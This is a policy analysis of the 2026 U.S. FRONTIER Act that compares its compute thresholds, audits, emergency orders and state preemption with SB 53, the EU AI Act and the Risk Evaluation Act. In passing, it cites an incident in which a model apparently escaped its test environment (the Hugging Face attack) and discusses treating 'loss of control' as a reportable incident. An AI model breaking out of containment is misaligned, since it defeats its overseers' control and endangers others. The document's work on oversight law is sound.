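In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed but judged that it would do more harm than good as written. He valued it mainly because it would let a federal agency write detailed rules. Illinois requires audits of frontier developers, but its law gives no agency express power to set auditing standards. Since developers choose and pay their auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. Similarly, he notes that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare, general safety framework, and the state cannot realistically demand a better one.

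He objected to the preemption clause, which covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock thinks courts would consider what a state law does in practice as well as how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down part of a California law that banned the sale of meat from pigs unable to walk. The sales ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law reserved to the federal government. By the same reasoning, the draft could have displaced a state rule on chatbots for children if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models. Bullock was even more concerned about the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when the risks might be greater.

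Other critics thought the federal duties were too weak. Mollenkamp reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and a commission of House Democrats said it did not "meet the enormity of the moment".

Seven weeks after releasing the draft, the sponsors introduced its frontier-AI provisions as a separate bill, with substantial changes. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face that week, and Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited it as a reason to act.

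| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the basic duties | Developers above a revenue minimum | Every developer above 10^26 operations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Who runs the system | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorised | A new Under Secretary, with no money authorised |
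| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate AI development | Those on transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| Duration of preemption | Three years | Permanent |

The sponsors met much of Bullock's objection by narrowing the preemption clause. He had written that replacing state rules on transparency, audits and incidents with federal rules on the same subjects would be a reasonable compromise. But they also removed the three-year limit, so a state that found the federal rules inadequate in 2030 could not impose its own in those three areas.

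### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model in almost the same words as SB 53, with the same threshold and the same way of counting training compute. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained such a model or "initiated the training" of one. Unlike SB 53, the bill does not mention the compute a company intends to use, so a company partway through a training run could argue that it has no frontier model until the total passes 10^26 operations.

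Above this basic tier are two more, which depend on a company's finances over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The figures include affiliates, and a company must check them on the first day of every month. Spending counts however the company treats it in its accounts. The tests would apply to four imaginary companies as follows:

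| Largest training run | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | $12 billion | $40 billion | Very large |
| 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | $4 billion | Large |
| 2 × 10^26 | None | $3 billion | Frontier developer only |
| 6 × 10^25 | $12 billion | $40 billion | Not covered |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that about five companies would be in the top tier. It praises the sponsors for closing a loophole in the June draft, under which a laboratory with plenty of investment but no revenue would have had no obligations. The bill closes the loophole only partly. The third company in the table would have to report safety incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit, and it would not have to publish a transparency report until it released a model to outsiders.

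The fourth company shows the larger gap. It spends as much as the first, but none of the financial tests apply to it because it trains more efficiently. Such a company is plausible, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Reports, audits and licensed verifiers

Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. It would also have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours.

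The bill's definition of an incident is much broader than California's. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model both count, even if nobody is hurt. In its commentary, the Canary Institute interprets "loss of control" to cover any model that breaks out of its test environment, an interpretation that would include the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill doesn't define the phrase. The duty also applies only to models above the compute threshold, and OpenAI's model may not have been above it.

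A large frontier developer would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it had done so. Neither the company nor the auditor could have a financial stake in the other. The company would register with Commerce annually, disclose its main owners, and report every three months on the risks of models it used internally. Commerce would publish a list of registered companies.

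In addition to an audit, the very large developers would need outside review by an independent verification organisation licensed by Commerce. This verifier would judge whether a company's promises and safeguards were good enough, whereas an auditor checks whether the company has kept its promises. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the company and Commerce at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that response was adequate.

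The verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard lets a very useful model pose more risk than a trivial one, which is sensible in principle. But a verifier with expertise in biological weapons may have little idea how much a model will contribute to medicine or economic growth, and the company has an incentive to give an optimistic forecast.

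Bullock complained that the June draft did not make clear what would happen if a company ignored its verifier. The July bill only partly fixes this. A company can be fined for refusing access or failing to respond, but the penalty clause does not mention a company that responds but declines to make the requested changes. Commerce could fill this gap when it writes minimum standards for safety frameworks, since a large developer must follow its framework. If the danger is imminent, the verifier must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

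Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million for each day they continued. A company that published its framework 100 days late could face a fine of $100 million, whereas SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The US attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports.

### Who would do the work

The bill would give nearly all of this work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks, verifiers and model modifications. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions. The bill authorises no budget and no special pay for technical experts, though the June draft had given CAISI both. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary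 without a Senate vote, although the department's other under secretaries need one.

Congress could still fund the office through annual spending bills, and the sponsors could add the missing provisions in committee. Without them, the office would probably miss its deadlines. According to the Canary Institute's commentary, the Under Secretary also could not issue subpoenas or demand documents after an incident, so Commerce would depend largely on what the developer chose to report.

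### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of casualties or damage above the same minimums as in SB 53. The Secretary's order could cover training and internal use as well as public release.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on a company on 1 March. The Secretary must first have given the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The Secretary has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. A final order issued on 14 April lasts until 13 July, and the Secretary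 can renew it for up to 90 days at a time but must make a fresh finding each time.

Except to bring constitutional claims, the company could not go to court until the Secretary issued a final order, so it might have to keep a model offline for six weeks without a judge examining the evidence. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

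Section 8 would also limit the government, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers some protection against a repeat of June 2026, when Commerce used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. A developer would get written reasons, a deadline and eventually review by a judge. But officials could probably still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a foreign military.

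The Secretary's power and the developer's protection both depend on the compute threshold. If a dangerous model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the Secretary normally could not use section 8 to stop it, and its developer could not invoke section 8 against an improvised export order. The main exception is for models derived from one already under an order. The developer could not evade the order by training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs, but the order would not bind an unrelated company that did so.

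### A threshold that can only rise

Under Section 3(f) of the bill, the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the compute and financial thresholds, but the section gives no power to lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted.

This fits badly with the criteria in the same section. The Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Although cheaper hardware can justify raising a threshold, better algorithms are usually a reason to lower it.

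Take the two estimates of algorithmic progress used earlier. If a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, then two years later, at the time of the first review, a model with the same ability would take:

At sixfold gains a year: 10^26 ÷ 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

At a doubling every nine months: 10^26 ÷ 2^(24/9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

By either estimate, the model would be well below the threshold. An Under Secretary who reached this conclusion could publish it but not act on it, and only a new act of Congress could bring the model under the law.

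One reasonable argument for the restriction is that elected legislators should decide on any expansion of the law. An official who could lower the threshold could extend the law and its heavy penalties to hundreds of companies that Congress never meant to regulate. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, praised the bill for covering only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic asked for the same one-way rule in California's SB 1047 in 2024.

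But the financial tests protect small companies from the costly duties. If the Under Secretary lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, a start-up that crossed it would have to publish a short report at each release and disclose serious incidents. It would not need an auditor until it had spent $1 billion and earned $50 million. The risk of overreach is therefore modest, while the risk that the law stops covering dangerous models has grown since July. Even before Anthropic's disclosure, the Canary Institute asked in its commentary for a power to lower the threshold. Congress could limit that power by setting a minimum of 10^25, or by giving itself time to veto a reduction, as the European Parliament and the Council can veto a delegated act.

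The section also contains a drafting error that the sponsors would need to correct. It cites definitions by letter, such as "subsection (l)", but the bill numbers them from 1 to 22. The intended meaning is clear enough, since "l" is the twelfth letter and the twelfth definition is the one for a frontier model.

### What the states would lose

Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the preemption clause targets laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could not adopt or enforce laws that imposed "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing laws, but the summary shows that the sponsors meant it to. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply general laws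 on fraud or negligence.

The preemption clause has a serious flaw because it protects anyone who builds an AI model of any size, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. If a company trained a dangerous model with 6 × 10^25 operations, it would have no federal duty to report an escape, and California could not impose one. AB 1, the California bill that would lower the state's threshold to 10^25, would lose much of its purpose. Each time the Under Secretary raised the federal threshold, more models would fall into this gap. The sponsors could close the gap by limiting preemption to the developers and models that the federal duties cover.

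The clause might also allow some stricter state measures. It covers disclosure, audits and reports, so it does not expressly stop California from capping the share of compute used for research, as SB 27 would, or from ordering a company to suspend a model. A developer could still argue that a state suspension order conflicted with section 8, and the courts would have to decide. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive.

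Another risk is that developers could challenge the federal transparency duties as compelled speech under the First Amendment, just as they could challenge SB 53. The Canary Institute warns in its commentary that nothing in the bill ties the preemption clause to those duties. If a court struck down the duties but left the clause in force, developers would be free of both federal and state transparency rules. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence saying that the clause lapses if the duties do.

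In November 2026 Trahan proposed a revision that would make the federal duties a minimum and let stricter state laws stand, as much American environmental law does. California could keep a lower compute threshold, and the gap below 10^26 would matter less. But developers would lose the single national standard they were to receive in exchange for federal oversight. Obernolte would lose it too, after spending months looking for a Democrat willing to accept preemption.

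### Anthropic's draft and the SAFE AI Act

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ on who can stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce acts first and a court reviews the final order later. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would first have to convince a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this arrangement, having lost two products overnight in June, but judicial approval would also protect its competitors from arbitrary or political orders. The drawback is delay, because judges can issue temporary orders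 within hours but would need technical evidence that the government may not have in the first days of an emergency. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary suspend a model for a few days and requiring a judge's approval after that.

Anthropic's draft would also let evaluators work without a licence. This could help at first, because few organisations can test frontier models and Commerce might take a long time to license them. But Bullock's criticism of Illinois's audits applies here too, because a company can look for a lenient evaluator if nobody checks the evaluators.

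Anthropic's public position on coverage has been stricter than the FRONTIER Act since June, when the company proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. Anthropic's draft would also preempt some state laws. After criticism, the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. It did not specify how much state law it is willing to override, which matters more to the states than the wording of any one clause.

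Another rival, the SAFE AI Act, is so far only an outline. Without legal text, nobody can examine its coverage, enforcement and effect on state laws as closely as those of H.R. 9925.

### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

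On 16 September seven Democrats and three Republicans, including Trahan and Obernolte, asked House leaders to act on AI at once, calling the summer's incidents "warning shots" (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, Saxena reported that none of the 11 AI bills approved by committees that summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have had a committee vote by early December.

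### The outlook from January 2027

The FRONTIER Act is very unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers and choose the committee chairs. Trahan already sits on Energy and Commerce, so she will have a better chance of getting a hearing and a vote. Her party will also have less reason to accept the preemption clause that she conceded in June. A bill closer to her November revision could plausibly pass the House in 2027, although Democratic leaders may prefer to spend time on data centres, jobs or child safety.

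Passage will be harder in the Senate, where Democrats will not have the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. They could not avoid one through budget reconciliation, because safety duties for AI developers would not qualify, so they will need Republican support. Hawley's work with Blumenthal shows that some Republicans favour strict federal rules, but others may insist on overriding state laws.

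President Trump could also veto the bill. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Trump has repeatedly asked for a national standard that displaces state laws, and a bill that let stricter state laws stand would not give him one. But his administration has already restricted models without a statute that clearly authorized it, and section 8 would give his Commerce Secretary that power explicitly. He might accept new federal duties in return for preemption of state laws, but many Democrats would then object.

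This disagreement over state laws makes passage in 2027 less likely than not, even though both parties have members who want federal rules. The most promising compromise would displace state laws only for developers and models that the federal law covers, and only for a few years. Another serious incident could change the odds quickly. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have helped turn a discussion draft into a bill, but the bill did not get a vote.

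Supporters could also try to add the legislation to the annual defence bill. They would not need to find separate floor time, but they would still face the 60-vote requirement that helped to defeat preemption in 2025. A bipartisan package would have a better chance if the leaders of the relevant committees agreed to include it.

Congress has passed AI legislation through a defence bill before. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, whose definition of AI the FRONTIER Act borrows, was part of the defence bill of December 2020. Trump vetoed that bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. But the 2020 act mainly organised federal research and imposed no safety duties on AI companies, so it attracted much less opposition than a compute threshold backed by fines would.

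## Where the European and American cases agree and differ, and why

European and American rules both require developers of models above a set amount of training compute to manage severe risks and report to a public authority. They differ in the consequences of crossing the threshold, who can change it, and the penalties for violations. The table compares the two main laws in force with two federal bills, the FRONTIER Act and the Risk Evaluation Act. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

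| | AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | House bill | Senate bill |
| Threshold | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Legal effect | Rebuttable presumption of high-impact capabilities | Definition of a frontier model | Definition of a frontier model | Definition of an advanced AI system |
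| Models below the threshold | Covered if they match the most advanced models or the Commission designates them | Not covered | Not covered, except models derived from one under an emergency order | Not covered |
| Who can change it | The Commission, up or down, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Only the Legislature, up or down | The Under Secretary, up only; Congress, up or down | The Secretary of Energy proposes a new definition and Congress must approve it |
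| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for breaking an emergency order | None stated; the minimum is $1 million per day |

The difference between a presumption and a definition matters most for unusual models. European law treats the compute figure as evidence of what a model can do, so a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can consider other evidence. The American texts use compute to define a frontier model, so they cover a harmless model above 10^26 operations and exclude a dangerous one below it. This definition does let developers tell from their compute whether they have a frontier model.

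The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would cover any AI system above the threshold, including one built only to predict protein shapes, while SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply only to general models.

The Commission's power to change the European threshold lasts for five years from 1 August 2024, then renews for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end (European Commission, *Article 97*). Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, so it has a duty to act as well as a power. But the Act sets no test for when a change becomes necessary, so the Commission is free to wait.

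### One developer and two models

Suppose an American company has $600 million in annual revenue and has spent $2 billion on AI over the past three years. It sells its models in California and the European Union. So far it has trained only small models, but its next one will take 5 × 10^25 operations to train.

That is five times the European threshold. The company must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. These duties don't depend on the company's revenue, which affects only the maximum fine, about $18 million.

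The model is at half the American threshold, so none of the three American texts would apply. The company's revenue is above SB 53's minimum of $500 million, and its spending is twice the FRONTIER Act's minimum for a large developer, but both financial tests apply only to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, shows that California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

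The company then trains a second model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler estimate would cost about $140 million. All four regimes now apply. The last column shows the company's maximum penalty for going 60 days without meeting one of its main duties, such as having a safety framework or taking part in federal tests.

| Regime | Main duties for the second model | Maximum for one 60-day violation |
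|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The same as for the first model | About $18 million |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish test results, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish and follow a framework, register, hire an auditor every year, report incidents within 72 hours | $60 million |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Join the Energy Department's testing programme, and hand over code, training data and weights on request | None stated; at least $60 million |

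For a company of this size, the penalty for a continuing violation of the FRONTIER Act would exceed the European maximum on the 19th day. For a company with $60 billion in turnover, the European maximum is $1.8 billion, and a single violation of the FRONTIER Act would have to last almost five years to cost as much. California's maximum is small for either company. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 has no clause that makes each day a separate violation.

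If the company's revenue fell to $450 million the next year, it would no longer count as a large developer in California or need a framework there. It would still be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, which requires only $50 million in total revenue over three years. Its European duties would not change.

The first model remains largely outside the American rules even after the company trains the second, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require a framework only for frontier models. The one exception in California is SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which covers catastrophic risks from any foundation model, so the company's safety staff would now be protected if they warned about the first model too.

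The company could escape all three American texts by stopping its second run just short of 10^26 operations, though this would gain it nothing in Europe. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, warn that developers might do this and release models that make more errors than they would have with further training. Stopping early seems unlikely under SB 53, where the paperwork costs little beside a $140 million training run. It is more plausible under the Risk Evaluation Act, since a developer might give up some capability to avoid handing its weights to the government.

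### Lawmaking institutions

Differences in how laws are made are the main reason the European Union has a general statute and the United States does not. European legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to a bill they were already considering. A Commission proposal remains pending until the Commission withdraws it, whereas a bill in Congress expires when that two-year Congress ends. Senator Romney's bill was introduced so late in the term that it expired after two weeks.

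The European bill also had fewer ways to fail. Even together, France, Germany and Italy could not block it without a fourth government, so they had reason to compromise. In the United States, a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto can stop a bill, and the EU has no equivalent of the veto.

European legislators also avoided the argument that has most divided Congress, over how much state law to displace, because an EU regulation automatically overrides conflicting national laws. In Congress, the votes gained by displacing more state law tend to be offset by votes lost on the other side.

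The state laws fit this explanation well, even though they show that American legislatures can adopt compute thresholds. Fewer people could block a bill in California, New York and Illinois, because those states have no filibuster like the Senate's and one party controlled both the legislature and the governor's office in each when the laws passed.

However, institutions do not explain what the laws contain. SB 1047 and SB 53 went through the same institutions, but only SB 53, the milder bill, became law. The federal hurdles can also be overcome. In 2025 the House voted 409–2 for the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The Senate's rules block compute thresholds because members disagree about them.

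American constitutional law also helps explain why the federal bills are so hard to update. In the European Union, an official can change the threshold, and either Parliament or the Council can object. Congress cannot use this arrangement, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber cancel an official's decision to allow an immigrant to stay in the country. Congress can now reverse such a decision only by passing a measure in both chambers and sending it to the president. Members who do not trust an agency with the threshold must therefore limit the agency's power in advance, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors did, or require a new law for every change, as Hawley and Blumenthal did in the Risk Evaluation Act. A new European threshold takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, while the Risk Evaluation Act would keep the old threshold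 until Congress acted.

### Where the leading companies are based

Another explanation is that Europe found it easy to regulate an industry based mostly elsewhere. France and Germany, which each had a prominent developer to protect, dropped their opposition once the heavier duties applied only above a threshold that neither developer was known to have crossed.

The EU's later changes to the Act support the same conclusion. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which gave relief to European manufacturers, banks and employers of every kind. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and Article 51, which contains the compute threshold, is not marked. The EU therefore relaxed the rules that most burdened its own businesses and kept a threshold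 that mainly burdens foreign ones. This is suggestive, although the rules were also delayed partly because national authorities were not ready.

California is hard to reconcile with this theory because it is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and was the first state to regulate them. Having the companies nearby can help a legislature because it can hear from their employees and be confident that its courts have jurisdiction over them.

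The companies' location helps explain why the state laws require so little. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills with the AI Act and finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California also paired its new duties with help for the sector. SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller innovators, although this part of the law depends on state funding.

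### Attitudes to precaution

Commentators often say that Europe regulates as a precaution while the United States waits for harm. The AI Act gives this view some support. Its presumption puts the burden of proof on the provider before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. The provider must also consider effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole, whereas SB 53 deals mainly with catastrophes.

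But several American measures are more precautionary than anything in the AI Act. Biden's order set a threshold for biological models a hundred times lower than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the EU has no separate threshold for biological models. The Risk Evaluation Act would keep a model off the market until its developer had joined a testing programme. It would also require the Energy Department to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a training run, which the European Commission has no express power to do.

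In 2026 the US Commerce Department forced two models off the market, while the European Commission appears to have restricted none. This contradicts the stereotype that Europe regulates AI more strictly than the United States.

Older research on other risks also casts doubt on precaution, the weakest of the four explanations. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener and colleagues, compared European and American regulation of 100 risks between 1970 and 2004 and found that neither side was consistently more cautious. Europe was stricter on some risks, such as genetically modified crops, and America on others, such as particle pollution. The political scientist David Vogel, however, argued in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that Europe had become the stricter of the two on many health and environmental risks since about 1990. Even on Vogel's account,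 the reasons were political and changed over time, so they are not evidence of a fixed European temperament.

### Rivalry with China

American opponents of regulation often argue that new obligations would slow domestic companies and help Chinese ones. The European Union also worries about competitiveness, but it has no company competing for the lead in AI, so the argument has less force there.

Rivalry with China has also produced American compute rules. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a Treasury Department rule on American investment in Chinese technology companies, which took effect on 2 January 2025. It prohibits certain transactions if the Chinese company's AI system took more than 10^25 operations to train, or more than 10^24 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals involving systems that took more than 10^23. Trump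 left the rule in place when he revoked President Biden's AI order later that month, and it has outlasted the thresholds that Biden's administration applied to developers and exporters.

Federal law can therefore forbid an American fund to invest in a Chinese company that trains the first model in the example, which takes 5 × 10^25 operations, but the same amount of compute triggers no federal safety duty for a Californian company. The Treasury evidently considers 10^25 operations, the figure the EU also uses, a useful warning sign, so doubts about compute as a measure cannot be the whole reason the federal government has no such threshold for domestic developers.

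The rivalry therefore helps explain which compute rules the federal government keeps, but it explains less about whether the government will regulate American developers. Members of Congress draw different conclusions from it. Romney's Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act proposed federal review as a way to protect the country's lead. Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test whether a foreign adversary could turn an American model into a weapon.

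### The Brussels effect

A European threshold can also affect Americans without any American law. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and expanded on it in a 2020 book. A global company may apply the EU's rules everywhere because this is cheaper than making a separate product for Europe. Bradford calls this the de facto effect. In the de jure effect, other governments copy the rules, sometimes because companies that already follow them want their domestic competitors to have to follow them too.

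Bradford sets five conditions for the de facto effect. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must concern something that companies cannot move out of the EU's reach, such as sales to European consumers. Making a different version for each market must be impractical or too expensive.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this theory to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would probably spread in both ways, and thought a de facto effect was especially likely among large American companies with high-risk systems. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution was more doubtful in an article the same year. He expected a global effect on AI in internationally traded products and on large online platforms, but thought companies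 could keep separate European versions of much other software, such as locally adapted hiring tools.

Both works predate the EU's compute threshold. A large general-purpose model meets Bradford's last condition better than a hiring tool does, because few companies would spend $100 million to train a second version for one market. The company in the example would test its first model once to meet its European duties. Americans would use a model with the same weights, so they would get some of the benefit of Article 55 even though no American law required the tests.

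Companies can vary a model's release by region much more easily than its training. They can delay a model in Europe, switch off a feature there or exclude Europeans from its licence. In 2024, Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 gave no rights to individuals living in the EU or companies based there. A developer could also apply extra safeguards only to European accounts. The de facto effect should therefore be stronger for testing and the security of weights than for limits on how people use a model. The condition about enforcement may also not be met while the AI Office has so few staff to evaluate models.

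There is little evidence that the EU's threshold had a de jure effect on American law. California, New York and Illinois took their figure of 10^26 from Biden's order, although the European figure of 10^25 was already law. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, Arizona's proposed HB 4098 used the compute, cost and distillation tests from New York's original RAISE Act. Other states did not use compute at all. Utah and Texas regulated particular uses of AI, and Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk systems, citing economic growth.

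California's AB 1 would match the European figure of 10^25, but a legislature that wanted a lower round number would probably have chosen it anyway.

### Whether the Code of Practice and SB 53 are converging

The duties are more alike than the thresholds are. Freshfields, an international law firm, finds that SB 53 and the AI Act both require formal risk assessments, public disclosures and incident reports. Under both SB 53 and the European Code of Practice, a large developer writes a framework describing which capabilities would be dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them.

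The similarity between SB 53 and the EU's Code probably comes from what the companies were already doing, rather than from California copying Brussels. Senator Wiener announced his expanded bill the day before the Commission published the final Code. Earlier drafts were public, so some influence is possible. But SB 53 built on the safety frameworks that major developers already published, and *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched existing company practices to the Code's safety and security measures. The companies had also made similar promises to governments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. On this reading, rules spread from the companies to both legislatures, which is nearly the reverse of the Brussels effect.

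Some direct evidence suggests that companies use one set of documents to comply with several laws. Anthropic said in July 2025 that it intended to sign the European Code, and in December it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53. Its page about voluntary commitments describes the document as its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". That description does not name the European Union, so it strongly suggests but does not confirm that the framework also serves the European rules.

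Anthropic keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which may go beyond what the law requires. The separation makes sense under SB 53 because California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. It could also weaken codification if companies put their firm promises in the voluntary document and only the legal minimum in the binding one.

SB 53 leaves some room for European influence. Large developers must describe how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks, and the Department of Technology must consider thresholds in international standards when it reviews the law each year. The FRONTIER Act has similar wording about widely accepted international practices, which could include the Code. But under California's one provision for substituted compliance, the Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance only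 with an equivalent federal rule on incidents in place of its own. It has no such power for foreign rules, so the provision does not help a company that already reports to Brussels.

The two systems still differ most on incident reporting. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the AI Act defines a serious incident much more broadly than California does, including environmental damage and violations of fundamental rights. The IAPP makes this comparison for high-risk systems, but Article 55 also uses the term "serious incident" for models with systemic risk.

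Suppose a thief copies the weights of the company's second model and nobody is hurt. Under the European Code, the company reports a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, while under the FRONTIER Act it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Under SB 53, it would not have to report the theft to California. One framework might serve for all three, but the company would still need a separate procedure for deciding whom to tell and when.
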